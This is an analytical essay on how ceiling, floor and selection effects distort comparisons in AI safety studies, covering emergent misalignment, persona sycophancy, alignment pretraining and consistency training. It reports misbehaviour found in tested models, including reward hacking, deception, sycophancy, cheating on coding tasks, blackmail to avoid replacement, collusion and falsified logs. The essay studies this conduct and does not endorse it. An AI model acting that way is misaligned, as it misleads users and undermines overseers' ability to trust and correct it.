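The correlation of −0.71 here comes entirely from noise, though it would look like strong evidence that training helps the least safe models most. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) gives the same result and describes its consequences in medicine. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported larger falls in patients who started with very high pressure, but the pattern disappeared under appropriate analysis.

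If the models' true rates differ and training raises them all equally, the expected correlation between starting score and gain is −0.71 times the square root of the share of variance in starting scores that is noise. In the study by Taraghi and colleagues, the four starting rates ranged from 55% to 94%, and chance variation in 330 responses accounts for only about 1% of their variance. Noise alone would produce a correlation of about −0.08, which is too weak to explain a strong pattern in that study. Noise matters much more when the models' true rates are similar. If true safe rates are close to 95% with a standard deviation of one point, the expected correlation on 330 prompts is about −0.54.

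A ceiling strengthens the relationship further. Let r be the correlation between scores before and after training, and let q be the standard deviation of the final scores divided by that of the starting scores. A formula in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after strokes, can be written as

correlation of starting score and gain = (qr − 1) / √(1 + q² − 2qr)

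If training pushes every model close to 100%, the final scores bunch together and q is small. The correlation is then close to −1 whether or not the starting scores predict the final ones. With q = 0.3, for example, it is −0.96 when r = 0 and −0.97 when r = 0.8.

Dividing by the starting score or the headroom doesn't solve this. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that the usual test is misleading for percentage changes too. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that the slope of gains against headroom and the slope of final scores against starting scores always add up to 1. If final scores are unrelated to starting scores, the first slope is 1, so every model appears to have gained in proportion to its headroom.

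Chiolero and colleagues compared several remedies on simulated measurements of children's body mass index. Comparing gains with the average of the starting and final scores often gave the wrong answer. It would also fail near a ceiling, where shrinking variation makes the correlation negative. Using a second, separate measurement of the baseline removed some of the bias but pulled the estimate towards zero. The most accurate method for two rounds of measurement was Blomqvist's, which corrects the slope of gain against starting score:

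corrected slope = (measured slope + k) / (1 − k)

Here k is the share of variance in the starting scores that comes from measurement error. If k is 0.1 and the measured slope is −0.1, the corrected slope is zero. Researchers can estimate k by testing each starting model several times. The correction removes the effect of measurement error but not the ceiling effect.

### Choosing items or models because they failed

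Some researchers test an intervention only on prompts that the starting model failed, to avoid wasting effort on prompts with no room to improve. This tends to produce an apparent gain whenever responses vary from run to run. Suppose that model S has a 70% chance of responding safely to each of 100 prompts and model T has a 90% chance. On the first run, S fails about 30 prompts and T about 10. If we then retest each model on the prompts it failed, with no training in between, S passes about 70% of them and T about 90%. Both seem to have improved from 0%, and T, which was already safer, seems to have improved more.

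*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how strong the pattern can be in real data. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, and overall accuracy was only 1.6 points higher for Llama 3.1. Cacioli excluded questions that both models always got right or always got wrong, then looked for changes larger than measurement error would explain.

| Llama 3's accuracy on the question | Questions | Reliably improved | Reliably worsened |
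|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 454 | 163 | 0 |
| 80% to 100% | 187 | 0 | 105 |

Taken alone, the first row makes the new version look purely like an improvement, partly because of the limits of the scale. A change had to exceed 16.7 points to count as reliable, so a question that Llama 3 answered correctly 10% of the time couldn't count as worse even if accuracy fell to zero. Not all of the change was an artefact, because Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology.

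Comparing one deterministic answer from each model was a poor way to identify which questions had changed. It flagged 329 questions, but 25% of these showed no reliable change over ten answers, and it missed 42% of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

Choosing models by their baseline scores has the same effect. Suppose a developer tests ten models, all with a true safe rate of 90%, on 330 prompts and then trains the three with the lowest scores. On average, those three scored about 1.8 points too low by chance, so they will appear to gain about that much even if the training does nothing. The developer can remove this error by retesting the chosen models before training and measuring their gains from the second score.

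## Which models does harmful fine-tuning change most?

Most models rarely misbehave before fine-tuning, so harmful training moves them away from a floor rather than towards a ceiling. Models with starting misbehaviour rates of 1% and 3% could rise by 99 and 97 points, and such a small difference in headroom hardly distorts a comparison. But the floor can hide the effect of training. Suppose harmful training raises the log-odds of misbehaviour by 2 in two models, one of which starts at 1% and the other at 0.01%. The first rises to 6.9% and the second to 0.07%. On 400 prompts, we'd expect about 28 unsafe responses from the first model and most likely none from the second, which would then seem to have resisted the training. An unchanged score can mean that the model resisted, that the test was too easy to register the change, or that the training was too weak.

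### Eight models and thirteen harmful datasets

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow task, has become a common basis for comparing models. In the first demonstration, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models using EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately: abusive content, hostility to humanity, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its 3,202 items come from existing benchmarks, with about 400 for each behaviour.

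The researchers trained each model once on each of 13 datasets, such as wrong medical or legal advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, with the same settings throughout. They dropped test items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code was not tested on requests for malware. They calculated the shift in each behaviour as the change in the misbehaviour rate divided by the largest possible increase from the starting rate. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. A model's overall score is its average shift across behaviours and datasets.

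| Model | Average shift | Change in capability, points | Change in coherent answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

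The harmful content of the training data caused most of these shifts. Domingues and colleagues also trained every model on a benign counterpart of each dataset, which in 12 of 13 cases had the same prompts with good answers. The benign versions shifted by −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for the harmful ones. Ministral shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, but no other benign version shifted by more than 0.090. Training on any code may have disrupted Ministral.

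The models rank in the same order as in the table even without dividing by headroom. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the published raw changes are 45 points for Ministral, 25 for Llama, 15 to 17 for the next four models, 4 for Gemma-4-31B and almost nothing for Qwen3.8-27B. Dividing by headroom makes little difference here because every model started below 18% on five of the eight behaviours. The order depends somewhat more on the training data. Rankings based on single datasets correlated with each other at 0.80 on average, but the rankings for faulty mathematics and bad medical advice correlated at only 0.33.

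### Deception and the choice of measure

Deception had the highest average starting rate of the eight behaviours, with individual models between 40% and 70%. Domingues and colleagues caution readers to interpret the shifts with this limited headroom in mind. We can estimate the changes in log-odds from the starting rates and raw changes in their appendix.

| Model | Deception before and after | Shift (headroom) | Raw change, points | Log-odds change |
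|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% to 85.1% | 0.641 | 27.3 | 1.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% to 75.4% | 0.587 | 35.3 | 1.52 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% to 75.2% | 0.583 | 34.5 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% to 69.7% | 0.446 | 23.7 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% to 82.6% | 0.425 | 12.3 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% to 74.2% | 0.408 | 17.8 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% to 71.3% | 0.334 | 14.1 | 0.62 |
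| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% to 62.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Ministral ranks first when change is divided by headroom, but third in raw points and log-odds, behind both Gemma-3 models. Gemma-4-31B ranks seventh in raw points and sixth in log-odds, but fifth on the headroom measure, because dividing by its small headroom more than triples its change.

The log-odds figures are approximate. Each final rate is the starting rate plus the average change over the datasets, and the log-odds of an average rate differ from the average of the log-odds. Raw changes don't have this problem. If each model's final rate had been 10 points above its average on half of the datasets and 10 points below on the other half, the average log-odds change would be 1.72 for Ministral and 1.60 for Gemma-3-12B, which would put Ministral back in first place.

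A few comparisons hold on any scale that preserves order. Gemma-3-12B started lower than Llama-3.3-70B and finished higher, so its deception rose more, at least on these averages. By the same reasoning, Ministral changed more than Gemma-4-31B. But Ministral started and finished higher than Gemma-3-12B, so which of those two changed more depends on the scale.

A model that starts near the floor can seem more resistant in percentage points than in log-odds. Gemma-4-31B's rate of dangerous content rose by only 3.1 points, compared with 7.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 9.6 for Gemma-3-4B. But it more than doubled from its starting rate of 2.5%, and its change in log-odds was slightly larger than theirs (0.84 against 0.73 and 0.78). Part of its low score on the leaderboard is therefore a floor effect. Gemma-4-31B does seem to have resisted the fine-tuning on hallucination, where a floor effect can't explain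 the result. Its rate started at 22.7% and stayed there, while the rates of six other models rose by 14 points or more on the same benchmark.

### Limits at both ends of an older test

Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight open-ended questions, which come from the first demonstration. Domingues and colleagues put these questions to all 104 of their harmfully trained models. After training on insecure code, the average misbehaviour rate was 0.00, although EMERGE measured a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. After training on faulty mathematics, the rate was also 0.00, although deception had shifted by 0.31. A researcher who used only the eight questions could have concluded that neither dataset had affected any of the models.

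At high rates of misbehaviour, differences between models seem to disappear. Models with equal rates on the eight questions often misbehaved in different ways, but the five with rates between 0.45 and 0.48 had very similar profiles across EMERGE's eight behaviours. Domingues and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, because models that misbehave very often have less room to differ. This is plausible for deception and hallucination, where Ministral's average rates reached 85% and 81%, but less so for hostility to humanity, where its average was 46%. Five models are also too few to rule out chance.

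### Lost capability and single training runs

A model that becomes less capable may score worse without becoming more inclined to misbehave. Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than 5 points on tests of science knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and both Ministral and Gemma-3-4B did. The researchers accept that part of Ministral's score may reflect this loss. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability and shifted much less. Across all the fine-tuned models, capability loss was only weakly related to shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination.

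Those correlations pool all eight models, so we can't tell from them how much of Ministral's score comes from confusion. Its largest shifts were in hallucination (0.73) and discrimination (0.70), where a confused model would also do badly. Its shifts in dangerous and abusive content were almost as large (0.64 each), and forgetting facts is unlikely to have caused those. Ministral probably became much more inclined to misbehave, though perhaps by less than its lead suggests.

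The fall in coherent answers raises a similar concern, because EMERGE leaves incoherent answers out of its rates. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts using only items they could score both before and after training, and the new values correlated perfectly with the originals. The missing answers therefore didn't affect the order of the shifts, but we don't know how these models would behave on prompts they no longer answer coherently.

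Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. The published intervals account for the choice of test items but not for the random seed, and Domingues and colleagues say that they understate the total uncertainty. (For hallucination, six of the eight intervals don't contain the estimate they accompany, so the intervals and estimates must have been calculated differently.) If repeating a run changed its shift by about 0.04, independently across datasets, the average over 13 datasets would have a standard error of 0.011, and the difference between two models would have one of 0.016. The four models in the middle of the leaderboard span only 0.039, so some of them could easily rank in a different order if the runs were repeated. Ministral's lead of 0.26 is far too large to come from the seed.

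### The model that didn't change

Qwen3.8-27B's average misbehaviour rate rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. The benchmark was hard enough to show a larger change, since other models' rates changed a lot on it and Qwen3.8-27B had plenty of room to get worse on hallucination (23.5%) and deception (62.3%).

Domingues and colleagues suspect the training method instead. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, another mechanism replaces standard attention, the usual way a language model combines information from different words. LoRA left that mechanism untouched, so it may have had less influence on this model than on the others. The researchers confirmed that the added matrices had finished training and were active during the test. But the model's capability, coherence and refusal rate also barely moved, which fits weak training better than a model that learned the harmful material and remained well behaved.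 Asking the model for advice on the subjects it had trained on would help to settle this. Good medical advice after medical training would mean the training didn't work, while bad medical advice with good behavior elsewhere would mean the model resisted the training's wider effects.

### Does size matter?

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each, and repeated the original GPT-4o experiment. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about a friend's betrayal. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the effect was the difference between the two versions' scores.

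Of the 12 open models, only two became significantly misaligned with both seeds, three with one seed, and seven with neither. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other. A study with one run per model could have classified this model as either resistant or vulnerable.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect across 13 models including GPT-4o. EMERGE found no clear relationship between size and effect, and Qwen3-8B shifted more than Qwen3-32B. The two results are compatible because the correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in EMERGE had 70 billion.

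The seven models that didn't react to insecure code did react to reckless medical advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on such advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned. Some of that effect isn't emergent, since medical advice overlaps with test prompts about harm and safety. But the result still shows that the test could register misbehaviour in those seven models.

The length of training also affects which models look resistant. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models at intervals during 40 steps of training on insecure code. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected open model, had learned at least 93% of the task but was not yet significantly misaligned, and no other affected model became significantly misaligned sooner. If the researchers had stopped every run at step 8, all 12 open models would have looked resistant.

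They also report that better-aligned models fell further, with a correlation of −0.60 between starting score and change. As with gains from safety training, this correlation can arise even if better-aligned models are not especially vulnerable. The formula given earlier yields −0.60 if final scores are unrelated to starting scores and have a standard deviation a third larger. The evidence is also weaker than the published p-value of 0.002 implies. That value corresponds to 24 independent observations, so the calculation seems to count both seeds of each model separately, although they share a starting model. With 12 observations, the p-value would be about 0.04. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the pattern may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning of any kind.

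### One dataset can be several treatments

The same data may not be an equally strong treatment for every model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to emergent misalignment. It covers 11 models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families and three datasets of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples each. More than 95% of OLMo's answers to the test questions were aligned before this training, but after training on any one of the datasets, more than 40% were misaligned.

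To estimate an example's influence, the researchers calculated whether training on it would shift the model's weights in a direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. They checked these estimates by removing examples and retraining OLMo 12 times for each condition. Training on all the career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random fifth hardly changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

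Estimates of which training examples had the most influence differed between models. On the automotive data, the estimates for most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. On the other two datasets, some correlations were negative. Different seeds of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the difference between models. Filtering OLMo's training data using another model's estimates generally changed OLMo's behaviour less than filtering it using OLMo's own.

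A model can therefore look vulnerable because a dataset happens to contain many of the examples that affect it most. Training OLMo on 5% of the harmful data produced misalignment rates from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples were used. EMERGE reduces this problem by averaging over 13 datasets, but a ranking based on insecure code alone may not apply to other harmful data.

All 11 models in Paulo and colleagues' study became misaligned. The study's peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times the rate in EMERGE. The studies differ in other ways, but the difference in learning rate is another reason to repeat the Qwen3.8-27B experiment with stronger training before calling the model resistant.

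### Ordinary training that lowers safety

Taraghi and colleagues studied fine-tuning with no harmful purpose and reported raw differences from the starting model, without adjusting for headroom. Across their 235 fine-tuned models, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The choice of measure can change which model appears to lose more safety. If safety fell by 10 points in both Llama, which started at 94%, and Mistral, which started at 55%, the falls would be equal in raw points. EMERGE's formula, which divides each fall by the starting safe rate, would make Mistral's fall 1.7 times as large as Llama's. In log-odds, Llama's fall would be 2.7 times as large as Mistral's.

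Llama and Gemma make the fairest comparison in the study because they started with similar safe rates, 94% and 92%. Gemma was the only model whose safety fell significantly on average, and its average fell in all 11 harm categories, while Llama stayed comparatively stable. Headroom can't explain the difference, since both models had over 90 points to fall. Their training differed slightly, however, because Taraghi and colleagues couldn't use DPO on Gemma for technical reasons. DPO gave much steadier results than supervised fine-tuning, although the average effects of the two methods differed by less than 2 points.

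The fine-tuning method could reverse the effect. LoRA and a related method that rescales signals inside the model often made Mistral safer. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra vectors that accompany the user's text, made it much less safe. A single number for Mistral's sensitivity to fine-tuning would hide these opposite effects.

Starting scores may also have affected the results by category. Child abuse content and adult content were among the safest categories before training, with average safe rates of 98% and 92%, and they had some of the steepest falls. Malware started at 68% and was the only category with a significant improvement. We'd expect this pattern if categories near the ceiling could only get worse. But fraud also started at 68% and had one of the steepest falls, so the content of the categories must matter as well.

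### Persona prompts and flat scores

System prompts can also make a model behave worse, without any training. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two models short system prompts describing a personality, then presented 20 false claims as a user's confident opinions and recorded how often each model agreed. They use "alignment floor" to mean a level of good behaviour that a model keeps whatever its persona, not the lower limit of a test.

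| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Agreeable | 15% | 35% |
| Conscientious | 15% | 40% |
| Open | 15% | 45% |
| Neurotic | 20% | 45% |
| Extraverted | 15% | 50% |
| Sceptical | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude is safe to customise and Nova is not. But with only 20 items, the rise from 30% to 50% means ten sycophantic answers instead of six. Their p-value of 0.17 for this difference is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.33. They rely more on the overall pattern, arguing that all five personality traits would raise Nova's rate by chance only 3.1% of the time. That calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they all use the same 20 answers without a persona as the baseline. If the six conditions were equally sycophantic, the baseline would be the lowest about one time in six.

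Claude's flat score is also hard to interpret. It had 85 points of room to rise, so the top of the scale wasn't limiting it. But Nova's largest rise was 0.85 in log-odds, and the same change would take Claude from 15% to about 29%. At that rate, if its answers were independent, Claude would still give three or fewer sycophantic answers out of 20 about 12% of the time. The sceptical persona also left Claude at 15%, even though the rate could have fallen. Claude may have failed the same three items under nearly every persona and found the other 17 too easy for any persona to matter. Items of intermediate difficulty would distinguish this from real resistance.

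Zhang and colleagues propose a general rule that a model is safe to customise if its highest and lowest rates across personas differ by less than 10 points. Chance alone would make many models fail. If a model's true rate were 30% under all seven conditions and its answers were independent, its highest and lowest rates on 20 items would differ by about 28 points on average. Chance variation shrinks near 0% and 100%, so models with extreme rates pass more easily, including those that are nearly always sycophantic.

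*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) ran a much larger test, with 275 personas and 4,950 prompts in 13 small open models. More agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic in nine of the models. In nine models, the average persona also made the model less sycophantic than it was with no persona, whereas all five personality traits made Nova more sycophantic. With enough prompts, a low rate doesn't have to hide an effect. Llama 3.1 8B's average sycophancy rate across personas was only 5%, yet the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was 0.87.

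Shah and colleagues call one of their null results a ceiling effect. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with users 100% of the time without a persona and with every persona, so an agreeable persona couldn't raise its rate. But the ceiling doesn't explain why no confrontational persona lowered the rate, which had up to 100 points to fall. The model may be so sycophantic that its rate stays at 100% even when a persona makes it less so, or it may be too weak to play the personas at all. The scoring, which looked for keywords and set patterns, could also have counted answers as agreement when they weren't.

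## Do alignment methods work equally well on different models?

Training meant to improve behaviour pushes misbehaviour rates towards zero, so a model's starting rate matters more than it does for harmful training. Even if a method lowers every model's log-odds of misbehaviour equally, the rate will fall by only a few percentage points in models that rarely misbehaved before training.

### The same post-training on four starting models

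In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the discussion of AI in a model's pretraining data affects its later behaviour. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents they had added, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

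The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The questions came from articles and textbooks about AI safety. Each article question had thousands of synthetic documents covering similar scenarios, but none were written for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

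| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had about the same effect on both sets of questions. Compared with ordinary web text, their effect was slightly larger on the article questions when measured in raw points (36 against 34), but slightly larger on the textbook questions when measured in log-odds (2.35 against 2.11). Memorised answers to particular scenarios therefore can't explain most of the effect.

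The starting rate of 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by choosing at random, or by always picking the first option, since the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The model trained on ordinary text may therefore have had little preference between the two actions. If so, the added documents created a preference for good behaviour more than they removed a tendency to misbehave. Lost capability is unlikely to explain the low rate of 9%, because confusion would push a model towards 50%.

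Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, and the model pretrained with documents about aligned AI did so on 9%. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25. They conclude that post-training dampens the effect of pretraining but doesn't remove it.

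A floor could produce some of this narrowing. The first model's fall from 45% to 34% is a change of 0.46 in log-odds. The same change would have taken the second model from 9% to about 6%, narrowing the gap to 28 points without weakening the effect of pretraining. But Tice and colleagues report that the second model's misalignment rose slightly after post-training, and a floor can't turn a fall into a rise. Since one model improved and the other got slightly worse, post-training narrowed the gap on every order-preserving scale. It removed part of the effect of pretraining, though over three-quarters of the gap in log-odds remained (1.65 out of 2.11).

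Tice and colleagues suggest that the post-training data didn't match the test. Its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic content, while the test questions dealt with deception and attempts to gain power. Item-level results could show whether this explanation is right. If it is, the model should have become misaligned on the questions least like the post-training data.

The model pretrained with documents about misaligned AI responded best to post-training. It started with a higher misalignment rate than the model trained on ordinary text and finished with a lower one, with or without the system prompt. Because the two models' rates crossed, Loftus's rule implies that its misbehaviour fell more than the other model's on any scale. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target later.

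Both results depend on small differences between single training runs. The two models that swapped ranks started only 6 points apart, and the rise in the model with documents about aligned AI was slight. Repeating the pretraining would take about 20,000 GPU hours per model, but repeating the much shorter post-training with several seeds would show whether these differences are stable. The researchers could also add harder questions, on which the best-behaved model still chooses the misaligned action about half the time, so that further improvement in that model is easier to see.

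### Gaps that close away from the training data

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding the same synthetic documents to the training of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The documents were added in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. One version trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same post-training in reasoning, with no safety training.

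On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the version trained on aligned AI was the safest and the version trained on misaligned AI the least safe, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions scored much higher on alignment. On five of seven chat tests, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same. The three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating. OpenAI concludes that the effect fades as the tests become less like the training documents.

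The larger model's high scores on the original questions left less room for a difference, so the smaller gap there doesn't show that the model was less receptive.

The closed gaps on the chat tests may not show a failure to generalise if the scores were close to 100%. Suppose midtraining on aligned rather than misaligned AI raises the log-odds of good behaviour by 0.6. If the less aligned version scores 80%, the other will score 88%, and a test of moderate size will detect the difference. If the less aligned version scores 97%, the other will score 98.3%. One of OpenAI's chat tests has 150 questions. With one independent answer per question, the standard error of that 1.3-point difference would be about 1.7 points, so the researchers would probably see no effect.

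Ceiling effects can't explain some of the results, because a ceiling compresses differences without reversing them. The version trained on misaligned AI behaved better than the version trained on aligned AI on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs, but worse on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The version trained on aligned AI scored highest on agentic tests of collusion and of falsifying logs, but lowest on an agentic test of checking long documents.

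These reversals are better evidence against a general benefit than the closed gaps are, although each version had only one training run. Both versions with extra documents also did at least as well as the version without them on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment, good or bad, may make the subject stand out more to the model.

Earlier measurements could help explain why the versions tied on some tests. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, so most of the tests had more room to show a difference when it began. If a gap was present at the start and disappeared only as all three scores approached 100%, that would suggest a ceiling effect. If there was no gap even when scores were around 70%, the documents probably had little effect on that behaviour.

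### Starting from models that misbehave

Researchers can avoid a floor by first training models to misbehave. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, did this with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models built to show a particular fault. They gave the models four faults:

- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
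- emergent misalignment, which they produced with risky financial advice
- reliance on a spurious clue when judging restaurant reviews
- sycophancy, measured by agreement with wrong answers to arithmetic problems

They then applied seven methods of consistency training, which encourages a model to respond in the same way to related prompts or across repeated samples. These methods need few human labels because the model's own outputs serve as training data. Five of them generate answers, then select, filter, revise or score those answers and train the model on the result. The other two, activation consistency training (ACT) and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), train a model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue as it would the same prompt without the cue.

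The table gives average changes in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The starting rates are averages over the organisms.

| Fault | Starting rate | Five answer-based methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious clue | 40.3% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
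| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training suppresses unstable faults such as reward hacking and strengthens coherent ones such as sycophancy. In percentage points, ACT's effect on reward hacking looks three times as large as its effect on emergent misalignment, but organisms with emergent misalignment started at an average rate of only 18%. Subtracting the average changes from the average starting rates leaves reward hacking at 20.9% and emergent misalignment at 0.8%. In log-odds, reward hacking then falls by about 2.5 and emergent misalignment by about 3.3. These figures are rough because the starting averages may include organisms that didn't receive ACT.

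The largest reductions may also come from damaged models. After ACT and BCT, average scores on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, were 28% and 26%, and guessing gives 25%. A model that can no longer answer questions is unlikely to exploit a coding test. (The capability results need checking, since one table gives averages of about 52% for the answer-based methods and another, apparently covering the same runs, gives 25% to 42% for each model.)

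Because the changes varied so much, Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell, which doesn't depend on the choice of scale. Reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160, but sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174.

Starting scores can still bias the count. The researchers excluded model organisms that failed to misbehave after the first stage of training, and selecting models for high starting scores makes their scores appear to fall even if nothing has changed. This bias strengthens the evidence for the rise in sycophancy and weakens the evidence for the falls in the other faults.

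A control experiment supports the same distinction. When the researchers trained models on their own most likely answers, with no selection or revision, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Self-training alone can therefore produce much of the fall in reward hacking, but most of the consistency methods made sycophancy worse than self-training did.

Scores that start at a test's floor have the opposite bias. On StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, the organisms' average score was 0.003 before consistency training. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, to an average of 0.113. We can learn little from the direction of the change, because scores that close to zero could hardly fall, but the size of the rise is concerning.

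### Does earlier training or size change the response?

Africa and Mani compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. In the 8B models, the answer-based methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the pretrained model and lowered it by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned one. They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback strongly protects against this side effect.

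A ceiling could produce the same result. The pretrained organisms must have started at 80.2% or lower on average to rise by 19.8 points. If they started at 60%, they rose by 0.97 in log-odds, and the same change would raise a model that started at 97% by less than 2 points. Across all the organisms, starting rates for sycophancy averaged 77.6% with a standard deviation of 28.5 points, which suggests many were close to 100%. The starting rates of the two Llama versions would show whether the instruction-tuned model resisted the training or had no room to get worse.

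The effect of size on reward hacking is harder to attribute to limits. The answer-based methods reduced reward hacking on average in models of up to 20 billion parameters, but in the 70B models it rose by 23.0 points on average and fell in none of ten runs. Rescaling the scores could not remove this difference. But the ten runs came from only two closely related models, Llama 3.1 70B and its instruction-tuned version, with one seed each. Africa and Mani also used lower learning rates and generally more passes through the data for these models, so size wasn't the only difference.

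Emergent misalignment fell in all ten of the 70B runs, by 22.2 points on average, compared with 1.8 points in the smaller models. The smaller models started at 18% on average, so their average couldn't have fallen 22.2 points even if training had removed the misalignment entirely. Some of the apparent advantage of size may therefore come from the difference in starting rates. But the smaller models didn't come close to the floor of 0%, so their lower starting rate alone can't explain why they improved so little.

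Checking headroom can also expose errors in a paper's figures. In an experiment on the source of the training answers, Africa and Mani report a baseline reward-hacking rate of 22.78% and a reduction of 39.0%. They define their changes as percentage points, but a rate of 22.78% can't fall by 39 points. Either the baseline or the unit must be wrong, and the result can't be compared with the others until we know which.

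### Moving the threshold for misalignment

To measure emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 and counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. Because the choice of threshold can change the size of an effect, they recalculated the results at five thresholds, using 509,453 scored answers from 20 evaluations before consistency training and 75 after it.

| Misaligned if score is below | Average change, points | Runs in which misalignment fell |
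|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 | 98.7% |
| 25 | −4.3 | 97.3% |
| 30 | −4.3 | 97.3% |
| 35 | −6.7 | 96.0% |
| 40 | −6.7 | 96.0% |

The threshold hardly affects the direction of the effect, but it changes the size by up to a factor of four. The results at 25 and 30 are identical, as are those at 35 and 40, probably because GPT-4o gave mostly round scores. The five thresholds therefore provide only three separate checks.

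Africa and Mani infer that consistency training mainly removes borderline answers, those scoring 20 to 40, and affects severe misalignment less. This is correct in raw points, since answers scoring below 20 account for 1.6 points of the fall and answers scoring 20 to 39 account for the other 5.1. But to tell whether severe answers were harder to remove, we also need to know how many there were before training.

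If 2% of answers had been severe (scoring below 20) before training and 20% borderline (20 to 39), training would have removed 80% of the severe answers and only about a quarter of the borderline ones, the reverse of the researchers' conclusion. If 16% had been severe and 6% borderline, training would have removed 10% of the severe answers and 85% of the borderline ones, which would support the conclusion. Knowing the share of answers in each band before training would settle the question.

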